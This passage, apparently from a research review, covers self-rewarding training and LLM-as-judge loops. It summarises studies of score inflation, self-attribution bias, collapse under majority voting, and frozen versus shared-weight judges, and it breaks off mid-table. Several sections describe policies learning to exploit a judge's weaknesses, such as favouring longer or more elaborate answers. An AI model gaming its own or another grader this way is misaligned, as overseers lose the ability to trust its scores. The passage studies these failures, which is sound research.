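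The inflation depended on the context given to each role. It was clear when GPT-3.5 had the same number of earlier rounds in context as author and as judge, and it was greater with three rounds than with one. When one role had three rounds and the other had one, the gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the same context matters more than its length. The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem, because each setting had only 23 essays, and a gap can be significant in one setting and not in another without the two settings differing reliably.

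The history in the prompt probably caused much of the inflation. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 score each version on its own, without the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. They suggest that the author and the judge, being the same model, misinterpret the rubric in the same way, and that the essays drift toward exploiting this shared error. But if the essays themselves exploited a weakness in GPT-3.5, their scores should have been inflated without the history too.

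A sample run in the paper's appendix shows how this might happen. After a first rewrite that mostly rephrased the essay, GPT-3.5 raised its score for details from 5 to 8. In the next round, it repeated much of its feedback word for word but gave higher scores. When the author model then returned the essay unchanged, the judge still lowered the score for details from 9 to 7, so chance also plays a part.

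One possible cause is that the judge expects a revision to be better. *MaRGen* (2025) suggests this may be why a reviewer model's scores for market reports rose from round to round. Another is anchoring, in which an earlier number influences a new estimate. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a randomly chosen low score. Seven models gave lower scores when they saw the note, by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B.

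The anchoring study shows that old verdicts can affect new ones, but anchoring does not explain the rising essay scores. The earlier scores in that loop were mostly lower than the later ones, so anchoring should have slowed the rise. High earlier scores might help keep inflated scores high, but the study did not test them.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated the same work more favorably when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Simply telling the model that it had written the work had very little effect, unlike in the label experiment by Chae and colleagues.

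The obvious remedy is to review each draft in a new session, without the history. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, documents and scripts containing 150 planted errors. He measured performance with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than a review in a new one. The study also excludes one run whose records Song could not verify. The evidence for avoiding repeated reviews in one session is therefore stronger than the evidence for always starting a new one.

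### Errors that stay in the text

A new session removes the old scores and feedback, but any mistakes in the draft remain. The next round starts from that draft, and nothing in the prompt marks the mistakes as new. Errors can therefore accumulate through the text, even without a judge or any change to the weights.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then merged them again in a new session. After ten such pairs, a perfect model would return the original document. The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields and scored how much of the content survived:

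| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

The damage accumulated but did not accelerate. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first pair of edits and 0.6 in the last, perhaps partly because many documents had fewer than ten distinct pairs of edits, so some pairs were repeated. The damage also varied greatly by document type. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept almost everything intact after 20 edits.

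## Training on one's own grades

An inflated grade in a self-correction loop affects only the text being revised, because the weights stay fixed. In self-rewarding training, it also changes the model that will grade the next batch, so the error can carry over into later grades.

### The original experiment

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The usual practice was to train a separate grader on human preferences and then freeze it. They objected that a frozen grader cannot improve during training, whereas a model that grades itself might improve at judging as it improves at writing.

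They took Llama 2 70B before any chatbot training and first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Their source, a public collection called Open Assistant, had human rankings of answers but no written verdicts. The researchers therefore had a model write the verdicts and kept those whose scores agreed with the human ranking. Each round of self-rewarding then had four steps:

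1. A fixed chatbot, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new requests.
2. The model under training wrote four answers to each request.
3. The same model scored each answer three times from 0 to 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the program averaged the scores.
4. The program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, discarded ties, and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization.

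The first of the paper's three iterations trained the model on human examples. Only the second and third trained it on its own grades, using 3,964 pairs and then 6,942.

| | Human examples only | One round of own grades | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Math, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
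| Grade-school math problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind the win rates and gave the scores out of 10. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and their verdicts broadly agreed with GPT-4's. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain, because the answers more than doubled in length and judges tend to reward longer ones. The win rate did not improve on requests involving mathematics and logic, and the researchers conclude that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

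People had written the answers in the test on which the judge's accuracy rose, so the rise does not show whether the model got better at grading its own answers, which is what the loop depends on. The experiment also had no comparison with a frozen judge and no measure of self-preference, and Yuan and colleagues leave open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading. The loop was not completely closed either, because Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive saved versions of the model to determine when each round of training should stop. This may have prevented some deterioration.

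A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), tested the judge on the kind of answers it would grade in training. It ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3 8B as a baseline for its own method, and kept answers from growing longer by preferring shorter ones when scores were close. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, so longer answers cannot account for all the benefit of self-rewarding.

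The judge improved much less clearly than the writer, which improved steadily. On pairs of answers by the original Llama 3 8B, the judge agreed with GPT-4 51.5% of the time before the first round and 56.5%, 52.7%, 55.7% and 53.0% after the four rounds, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also tested the judge on pairs made up of the answers it had ranked highest and lowest, as in training. Agreement on these pairs fell from 61.7% to 54.9% after two rounds and then rose to 64.4%.

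### Why a bonus for one's own work cancels out

In the self-rewarding loop, the model writes every candidate it judges, so if it favors its own text, it favors all of them. If it adds half a point to each, two answers that deserve 4 and 3 get 4.5 and 3.5. The same answer still scores higher, so the bonus doesn't change the training pair.

The same holds when the size of the rewards matters. In the standard model of preferences, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

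P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r is the reward for each answer. Adding a bonus b to both rewards multiplies every term by exp(b), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023): adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a request changes neither the preferences nor the policy that training aims for. Reinforcement learning methods that compare each answer's reward with the average for its group also remove the bonus.

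When a model trains on its own grades, a strong bias toward its own answers over other models' may do no damage, because a bonus added equally to every candidate doesn't change their ranking. The bonus is unequal if some candidates come from a person or another model, or if the judge recognizes some of its own answers more readily than others. Even a judge that is perfectly fair to other models may do damage if it ranks its own answers badly.

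Training a model on its own grades can also fail when scores approach the top of the scale, as happened in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Besides writing and judging answers, the model acted as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own verdicts on the same answer and picking the better one. The researchers then trained the model's judging on these choices. The meta-judge picked the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. After two rounds, the judge's average score for the original model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed.

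This inflation did not prevent the model from improving. The adjusted win rate reached 39.4% after four rounds, 4 points above the baseline, and the judge agreed with GPT-4 somewhat more often than the baseline judge did. One would expect this if most of the inflation raised all answers' scores equally and so canceled out when they were compared. But scores crowded near 5 make it harder to distinguish a good answer from a better one. The researchers, who had stopped training the judge after the second round, name this as a limit on further progress.

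### How a preference for typical answers compounds

A judge's preference for some of the model's own answers over others does not cancel out during training. If the judge favors the most typical answers because they are familiar, training makes those answers more common, and they become even more familiar to a judge that shares the model's updated weights.

A simple illustration shows how quickly this can build up. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time, and the reward for each answer is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives it. Each round multiplies the policy's current probabilities by the exponentiated reward and rescales them to add up to 100%:

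new probability of A = p_A × exp(r_A) / (p_A × exp(r_A) + p_B × exp(r_B))

This is the best possible policy for a training objective that gives equal weight to earning reward and staying close to the current model. Because the exponential of a logarithm is the original number, the first round squares 0.6 and 0.4. The results, 0.36 and 0.16, rescale to 69% and 31%.

If the policy and judge share weights, the judge's probabilities in the second round are also 69% and 31%. A frozen copy of the original model would still use 60% and 40%.

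| Probability of answer A | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge shares the policy's weights | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Judge is a frozen copy | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |

The odds of A against B start at 1.5 to 1. A frozen judge multiplies them by 1.5 every round, while a judge with shared weights squares them. Freezing the judge slows the drift but doesn't stop it, and A would still reach 96% after seven rounds. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after one round of training on deliberately corrupted rewards, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points with shared weights but by only 0.1 with a frozen judge.

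The drift is useful if A is correct, because the model's accuracy on the question rises from 60% to 96%. If B is correct, accuracy falls from 40% to 4%. If the model faces ten such questions and its likelier answer is correct on seven, its average accuracy rises from 54% to 68% after three rounds with shared weights. By then the model gets the other three questions wrong almost every time, and its average can never exceed 70%. A test that reports only average accuracy would show steady improvement.

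In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this process sharpening. They assume that a model cannot create information it does not already have, but can learn to give its best answers more often. They are optimistic because models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one. A judge that really checks the answers can reward B even though A is more common, a possibility the illustration leaves out.

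### A guarantee of confidence, not correctness

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyze the loop mathematically with the same reward as in the illustration, the logarithm of the model's own probability. They prove that repeated rounds make a model increasingly confident in its top answer, even if it starts out unsure. Their main theorem limits how often the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, where δ is a small number. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of questions on which this happens is at most

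1/(γ δ √n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Here n is the number of training pairs per round and T is the number of rounds. κ₀ is the starting model's uncertainty, measured as the average of 1 divided by the probability of its top answer (1/0.6, or about 1.67, in the illustration). The constant c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives to its top answer on any question, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the top answer and the runner-up.

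The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero in every round. It also assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the model's weights represents the ideal policy exactly.

The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the starting model's lack of confidence fades, but its mistakes can remain. A model that becomes certain of A satisfies the theorem's guarantee whether A is right or wrong. In the illustration, the answer that leads at the start stays in the lead in every later round. Fu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the shrinking term as the loop overcoming a poor start, and describe it as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

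Extra rounds also help less than "exponential" suggests, since they can at most halve the bound. Because c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ₀ is at most 1/c, so the shrinking term is never larger than the constant term beside it.

The bound is also weak for long answers. If a model gives each fragment of its most likely answer a probability of 90%, an answer of 100 fragments has a probability of about 0.003%. The bound then guarantees little unless n is well above 1/c, or about 38,000 pairs. For 500 fragments, 1/c exceeds 10²². The theorem is more relevant to short final answers than to essays, and it does not directly cover a judge that reads an answer and writes out a score, as in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

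### Early gains, then collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested several rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, without an answer key. One is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is close to the reward in the illustration. Another is majority voting, in which the model answers a math problem several times and every attempt that reaches the most common result gets a reward of 1. The researchers excluded general self-rewarding with a prompted judge from their analysis, so their results bear on it only indirectly.

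Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 math problems. At first, training on the model's own majority-vote answers worked as well as training on the correct answers. Later, the model's attempts kept agreeing more with each other while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied the settings and tried five kinds of reward, but nearly every run eventually deteriorated. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 training steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, since every extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding the average log-probability led to repetitive text.

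To see whether training corrected errors, the researchers also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

Training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. Even when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, accuracy on other problems improved. They suggest that a small set changes the model too little to damage its general abilities. The model may also have been right more often than not on the other problems, in which case becoming more decisive would have helped there.

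Wrong majority answers seem to cause most of the damage on larger sets. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on majority answers improved and then deteriorated rapidly. The majority answers became less accurate before the model's performance dropped. When the researchers removed the wrong majority answers from training, performance stabilized.

### Three measures of a self-confirming loop

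Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, examined this failure more closely. They define three measures, each of which compares the reward an answer received with some other reward:

- **Noise** is the average difference between the reward used and the correct reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **Self-feedback** is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used and the reward that the policy's own outputs alone would have produced. It is 1 if the reward depends on nothing else.
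- **Symmetry bias** shows whether the errors lean toward rewarding wrong answers or denying reward to right ones. It is the ratio of missed right answers to rewarded wrong answers, minus the ratio one would expect if errors struck right and wrong answers equally often. A negative value means too much reward for wrong answers.

Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each. On the first, six attempts are right and form the majority, so majority voting makes no mistakes. On the second, six attempts give the same wrong answer, three are right and one gives another wrong answer. Voting rewards the six wrong attempts and denies reward to the three right ones. Nine of the 20 attempts are therefore misjudged, so the noise is 45%. The ratio of missed to wrongly rewarded answers is 3/6, or 0.5. Nine attempts were right and eleven wrong, so evenly spread errors would give a ratio of 9/11, or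 about 0.82. The symmetry bias is the difference, 0.5 − 0.82 = −0.32. Self-feedback is 1 because the rewards come entirely from the model's own votes.

The example also shows why confident mistakes are the main problem. If nine of the ten attempts at the second problem had agreed on the wrong answer, voting would have rewarded all nine. Voting makes almost no errors when the model is confidently right.

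In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, the researchers started from correct rewards and added two kinds of error, rewarding wrong answers and failing to reward right ones. More noise lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage. Coupling the rewards closely to the policy strengthened whatever the policy was already doing, which helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

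They then returned to ordinary majority voting and used the answer key to correct some of its errors during training:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of rewards for wrong answers | 66.6% |
| 30% of rewards for wrong answers | 75.4% |
| 50% of rewards for wrong answers | 83.1% |
| All rewards for wrong answers | 96.0% |
| All missing rewards for right answers | 74.8% |

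Part of this contrast follows from how majority voting works. A wrong majority has more votes than the right answer, so there are more wrongly rewarded answers to correct. Correcting all of them also leaves every attempt at such a problem with a reward of 0. Training uses only differences in reward within a group of attempts, so it in effect skips the problem. The experiment therefore closely resembles removing wrong majorities, as in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, and both results support the same conclusion, that a model can learn a great deal from its own votes if something prevents it from learning its confident mistakes.

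### Combining several models' votes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues try to find those mistakes without an answer key by using an ensemble, a group of models that grade together. In its basic form, two copies of one model train on different parts of the data. For each problem, both copies write eight answers, and the program pools the votes. When the vote is decisive, the reward is close to all or nothing. When the vote is split, minority answers get partial credit, and the program leaves some of the doubtful answers out of the update. After training, the program merges the copies into a single model.

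The following results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of competition problems and for Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic, where the ensemble had four copies. "At least once" is the share of problems that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts for competition math, or at least one of 16 for arithmetic.

| Source of reward | Competition math, average | At least once | Arithmetic, average | At least once |
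|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| The model as prompted judge | 13.4% | 22.5% | 48.3% | 70.6% |
| Majority vote of one model | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Checked answers | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

On competition math, the best other self-rewarding method, which also compares answers to rephrased versions of a question, averaged 35.3%. The paper reports that the ensemble scored 6.2% higher than this method in relative terms (2.2 percentage points) and came within 3.6% (1.4 points) of training on checked answers. The ensemble slightly outperformed training on checked answers on two of the six test sets but scored 23.3% against 32.1% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition. On arithmetic, it remained more than 20 points behind.

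The arithmetic results for majority voting look a lot like sharpening. Average accuracy rose by 16 points, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once fell from 89.2% to 60.2%, barely above the new average. The model now gave nearly the same answer every time and no longer found many of the correct answers it used to find occasionally. The ensemble lost fewer of these answers, and training on checked answers raised both average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once.

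The prompted judge, which is closest to the method of Yuan and colleagues, roughly halved accuracy on competition math but improved it on arithmetic. In three further tests with other models, it raised accuracy from 30.7% to 41.7% on arithmetic and from 48.7% to 52.8% on general knowledge, but lowered it from 13.5% to 10.9% on competition math. Accuracy fell only in the harder settings, where a model may be least able to tell that a plausible solution is wrong.

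He and colleagues found a similar benefit on number puzzles, in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. These puzzles can be hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. Accuracy kept improving when the model graded its own solutions, and the accuracy of a version trained to follow instructions rose from just above 60% to more than 80%.

Pooling the votes accounts for most of the ensemble's advantage. On arithmetic, replacing one model's majority with the pooled majority raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%, and the refinements added another 3.9 points. On competition math, adding copies made little difference when the total number of answers stayed the same. Two, four and eight copies averaged 37.5%, 37.6% and 37.2%.

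All the copies start from the same weights, so at first they have the same blind spots. They come to disagree only because they train on different data and sample different answers. At the start of training on competition math, the pooled vote was only 0.5 points more accurate than the average copy. This advantage grew to 4.9 points partway through and shrank to 2.1 by the end. Pooling can correct a mistake that only one copy makes, but it will still reward a mistake that they all inherited.

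## Freezing the judge, or training it alongside the policy

In the two-answer example, freezing the judge slowed the drift toward the model's favorite answer but didn't stop it. In their experiment with deliberately corrupted grades, Zhu and colleagues compared, in real models, frozen judges with judges that shared the policy's weights.

### How often a model's grades are right

The experiment needed a measure of how well the model grades its current answers, since those grades drive the next round. If o is the reward that an outside judge gives an answer and r is the reward that the model gives it, both between 0 and 1, then

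agreement = average of (1 − |o − r|)

over answers written by the current policy. Zhu and colleagues call this self-reward fidelity. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it is the share of answers on which the two judges agree. The outside judge was OpenAI's GPT-5. Answer quality was the average reward from GPT-5, which in the main experiments means the share of answers it considered safe. A safe answer refuses a harmful request and gives no dangerous information in reply to a harmless one.

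This measures judging error, not the model's preference for its own text. The model never compares its answers with another model's, so low agreement could mean that it is lenient toward its own work, too strict, or bad at telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

Agreement also depends on how good the answers are. Llama 3.1 8B started with an answer quality of 89.9% and agreed with GPT-5 84.8% of the time. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed more often, 89.9% of the time, but it would be useless for training because it never rates one answer above another.

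### One bad round, then two kinds of judge

The controlled experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and had three steps:

1. The model wrote several answers to each safety question and graded them. The researchers then flipped some of the grades that had matched GPT-5's. Flipping 15% of them lowered the initial agreement from 84.8% to 72.1%.
2. The model trained on these grades for one round. Both versions of the experiment used the same questions, answers, grades, settings and random seeds, so they produced practically the same model.
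3. Training continued for two more rounds, with no more flipping. In one version the updated model graded its new answers, and in the other the original model graded them. The policy kept learning in both.

Any difference that appears after the first round should therefore come from the judge. This table shows how answer quality changed over the last two rounds, in percentage points:

| Correct grades flipped | Initial agreement | Shared weights | Frozen judge |
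|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% agreement, the first round caused a drop of only about half a point. Almost all the damage came later, when nobody was corrupting the grades any more. Because the policy and the judge shared weights, the slightly worse model was also a worse judge, and its grades made the next model worse again.

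At 17.0%, the first round alone caused a drop of almost 30 points. The version with the frozen judge then ended at about 54%, and the version with shared weights ended at 11.6%. Freezing the judge prevented most of the later decline but did not reverse the first drop.

Two stress tests with altered training prompts gave a similar result. In each test, answer quality fell about as much in the first round with a frozen judge as with shared weights. Over the next two rounds, quality with shared weights fell by another 12.9 points in one test and 9.3 in the other, while quality with a frozen judge rose by 0.3 and 1.6 points. When the researchers extended the shared-weights runs to six rounds, quality kept falling, to 41.4% and 25.6%. By then agreement was almost equal to answer quality, as it would be for a judge that passes nearly every answer.

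Without corrupted grades or altered prompts, sharing weights between the judge and the policy worked slightly better than freezing the judge. Llama 3.1 8B reached an answer quality of 92.2% with shared weights and 91.5% with a frozen judge. The judge's agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8% to 91.1% with shared weights and stayed at 84.8% when frozen. Ordinary self-rewarding also improved the study's two Qwen models, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 86.6% to 90.1% on safety and Qwen3-4B from 62.4% to 69.6% on general knowledge.

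The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did much worse. It started with a similar answer quality, 88.6%, but an agreement of only 71.8%, and after three ordinary rounds its answer quality had fallen to 45.4%. It began to improve only when the researchers corrected about 30% of its wrong grades before training. The level of agreement a model needs seems to vary, so a developer cannot rely on one safe threshold. However, checking for a decline takes few outside labels. With 32, the estimated agreement averaged 90.5% for a healthy Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for one damaged in a stress test, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points.

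The flipped-grade experiment covers one model and one task, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to others. The researchers compared frozen judges with judges trained alongside the policy only on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A frozen-judge run on Llama 3.2 3B would have been especially informative, because that model collapsed without any interference.

### Why a bad update to the writer damages the grader

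Training moves a model's weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each update takes a small step the opposite way. Suppose the model has one loss for writing and another for judging. If an update uses only the writing gradient, the judging loss changes too, by approximately

change in judging loss ≈ −η × (writing gradient · judging gradient)

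where η is the size of the step and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results.

If a model has two weights, a judging gradient of (2, 1) and a writing gradient of (1, 1), the dot product of the gradients is 2 + 1 = 3. A writing update with step size 0.01 then also makes the model a better judge, lowering the judging loss by 0.03. If bad grades change the writing gradient to (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, and an update of the same step size raises the judging loss by 0.01. The model learns the wrong lesson about writing and also becomes a worse judge, so its next grades will be less reliable.

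Zhu and colleagues prove that both effects occur whenever the step is small enough. Their measurements fit the argument. The two gradients mostly pointed in similar directions when GPT-5 supplied the grades for writing, and in opposing directions when the model supplied them during a stress test. But the proof covers only a single update. It does not show that bad grades must reverse the product or that many such updates add up to a collapse, and they leave the connection between rounds to future work.

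A frozen judge avoids the problem because its weights do not change. The policy can still learn bad habits from the judge's grades, as the 30-point loss in the first round showed.

### Shielding the grader

The gradient argument suggests a compromise in which the model continues to grade itself but training limits how much each update can change its grading. Zhu and colleagues choose 16 pairs of questions and answers as probes. For each probe they compute

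verdict score = ln(probability of "safe") − ln(probability of "unsafe")

and find the gradient of this score, which shows what changes to the weights would alter the verdict. They recompute these 16 directions at the start of each round. During training, they halve the part of every update that lies along any combination of them and leave the rest alone. If the first of two weights were the only one that affected grading, an update of (4, 3) would become (2, 3).

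The method needs no outside labels and added about 2.4% to the training time. On ordinary prompts, it lowered the final answer quality of the three stronger models by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, slightly below the model's original level.

The comparison with freezing has no clear winner:

| Model and prompts | Before training | Shielded shared weights | Frozen judge |
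|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary prompts | 89.9% | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stress test | 89.9% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stress test | 86.6% | 81.7% | 79.4% |

The differences are small, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that they are statistically significant. The Qwen result is also weaker evidence about freezing than it seems, because the version with the frozen judge had already fallen to 79.1% after the first round, when both versions were using grades from the same starting model. The shielded version was ahead from that round on, so at least part of its advantage came from weakening a harmful update to the policy, not from having a better judge. Smaller updates alone did not explain the benefit, since shrinking them without choosing a direction left Qwen at 67.3%.

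The shield also blocks useful learning, because it does not distinguish changes that would improve the grading from those that would harm it. The researchers used outside labels to classify what the shield removed from Llama 3.1 8B's updates in the third round. In the stress test, 76% of the removed part would have harmed the grading and 15% would have helped. On ordinary prompts, 40% would have harmed it and 45% would have helped, with the rest unclear.

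### Does a fixed judge limit progress?

Even a good frozen judge may become less useful as the policy improves. Once the policy's answers meet every standard the judge can check, better and worse answers get similar scores, which provide little signal for training. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests this argument with a loop of three models. A challenger writes tasks that are hard for the policy, the policy learns to answer them, and a judge scores the answers and is then trained too. In the main analysis, the challenger and the policy both start as Qwen3-4B-Base. The judge is a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers had already trained to score answers.

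The judge does not learn from its own scores. Its labels depend on how each answer came about:

- The policy's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the policy has trained to answer such tasks.
- An answer assembled from the policy's solutions to several smaller subtasks counts as better than the answer the policy gave in one attempt.

For each pair, training minimizes

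loss = −log σ(score of the "better" answer − score of the "worse" answer)

with σ as in direct preference optimization. If the judge has a weakness for, say, confident answers, that weakness plays no part in deciding which answer gets the label "better". A self-rewarding model has no such protection.

The labels can still be wrong if the assumptions behind them are wrong. To check, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In the first round, its verdicts matched 87.9% of the labels that favored the policy over the challenger, but only 21.1% of those that favored the assembled answers, apparently because the policy was still too weak to solve the subtasks reliably. Training used equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, so if Claude's verdicts are taken as correct, only about 55% of the first round's labels were right. The match rate for labels favoring assembled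 answers passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, while the rate for labels favoring the policy fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder.

Despite this poor start, training the judge improved the final policy. The table shows average benchmark scores for tasks with checkable answers and for open-ended tasks:

| | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
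| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained alongside the policy | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a frozen judge, the policy gained about four fifths as much on checkable tasks, and three fifths as much on open-ended ones, as it did with a judge trained alongside it. Both policies improved at a similar pace for three rounds. The one with the frozen judge then leveled off, while the other kept improving through the tenth round.

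Chu and colleagues conclude that the policy had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could evaluate. Another of their results makes this explanation less certain. The policy's overall score was 35.8 with a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge and 34.5 with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge. If the judge's ability set the limit, the larger judge should have allowed more progress, assuming it was the better judge.

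The policy may instead have learned to exploit particular weaknesses of the frozen judge. On a separate test of judging, training the 8-billion-parameter judge alongside the policy raised its accuracy from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs in which the better answer had the plainer style, but lowered it from 97.4% to 96.7% on pairs in which the better answer had the more elaborate style. Style had less influence on the trained judge's decisions, which would matter increasingly as the policy learned what the judge scored highly.

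A fixed judge can also support several rounds of progress if it has information the policy lacks. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge read a source document, wrote grading criteria based on it and checked the policy's answers against them. The policy did not see the document and had to search for the information. Three models trained this way improved in each of three rounds on open-ended benchmarks graded by GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen2.5-7B's average score, for example, rose from 24.4 to 30.9, then 33.0 and 34.8.

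Three rounds may be too few to reveal a limit. The last round brought the smallest gain for all three models, and the frozen version of J-Zero also did well for three rounds. A plateau could have another possible cause. When Kwan and colleagues froze the model that wrote the tasks, improvement stopped after the first round because the tasks were no longer just beyond the policy's ability. They also had to reduce the reward for very long answers, because the judge tended to favor them and the policy had learned to write them.

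A compromise is to keep the judge fixed but update the criteria it applies. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a model alternates between learning to write grading criteria and learning to answer questions. The criteria are meant to help a small frozen judge tell good answers from bad ones, and training compares the policy's current answers with its earlier ones. This approach averaged 69.5 on twelve benchmarks, about one point more than training the two skills one after the other (68.4 to 68.7). A judge with only 0.6 billion parameters was enough to reach an average of 70.0, perhaps because good criteria leave the judge with little to work out.

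### A judge that learns from its own copy

Judges that train on generated labels usually keep some outside input. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing such methods by the evidence that still anchors the judge. In J-Zero, that evidence is the judge's earlier training and two assumptions about which answers are better. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) removed all outside labels from the reward.

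Their experiment trains only a judge and involves no policy. In the main version, Qwen3.5-9B reads an answer and a rubric, reasons about each criterion and decides "yes" or "no". It makes eight attempts. A checker reads the reasoning and verdicts in each attempt and scores the attempt from 0 to 4, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The checker is a copy of the same model, and the program refreshes it after every update.

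The judge therefore produces its own rewards, in the sense that the same weights do both jobs. The outside inputs are fixed rubrics, answers from a varied pool of models, and 100 examples with human-verified labels, which the researchers used only to decide when to stop training. Because most of the answers come from other models, the judge does not have to keep up with a policy that is learning to get higher scores from it. But if the judge misreads a criterion, its copy may misread it in the same way and reward the mistake.

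In an early version of the method, the judge and the checker both answered "yes" or "no", and the reward was the checker's share of "yes" answers. Because the two roles shared weights, training made "yes" more likely in both. The average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but the judge's accuracy improved by only 0.1 points. After the researchers changed the checker's output to a single score, the reward rose by a similar amount and accuracy improved by 6.3 points. This is an example of the coupling that Zhu and colleagues describe, and here the change of format removed much of it.

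Liu and colleagues compared the updated checker with a frozen copy of the starting model and with a larger frozen model, Qwen3.6-27B. These are the judge's results with each checker, at the best point in training:

| Checker | Human-verified examples | Medical answers | Choosing between two answers | Summaries (correlation with people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
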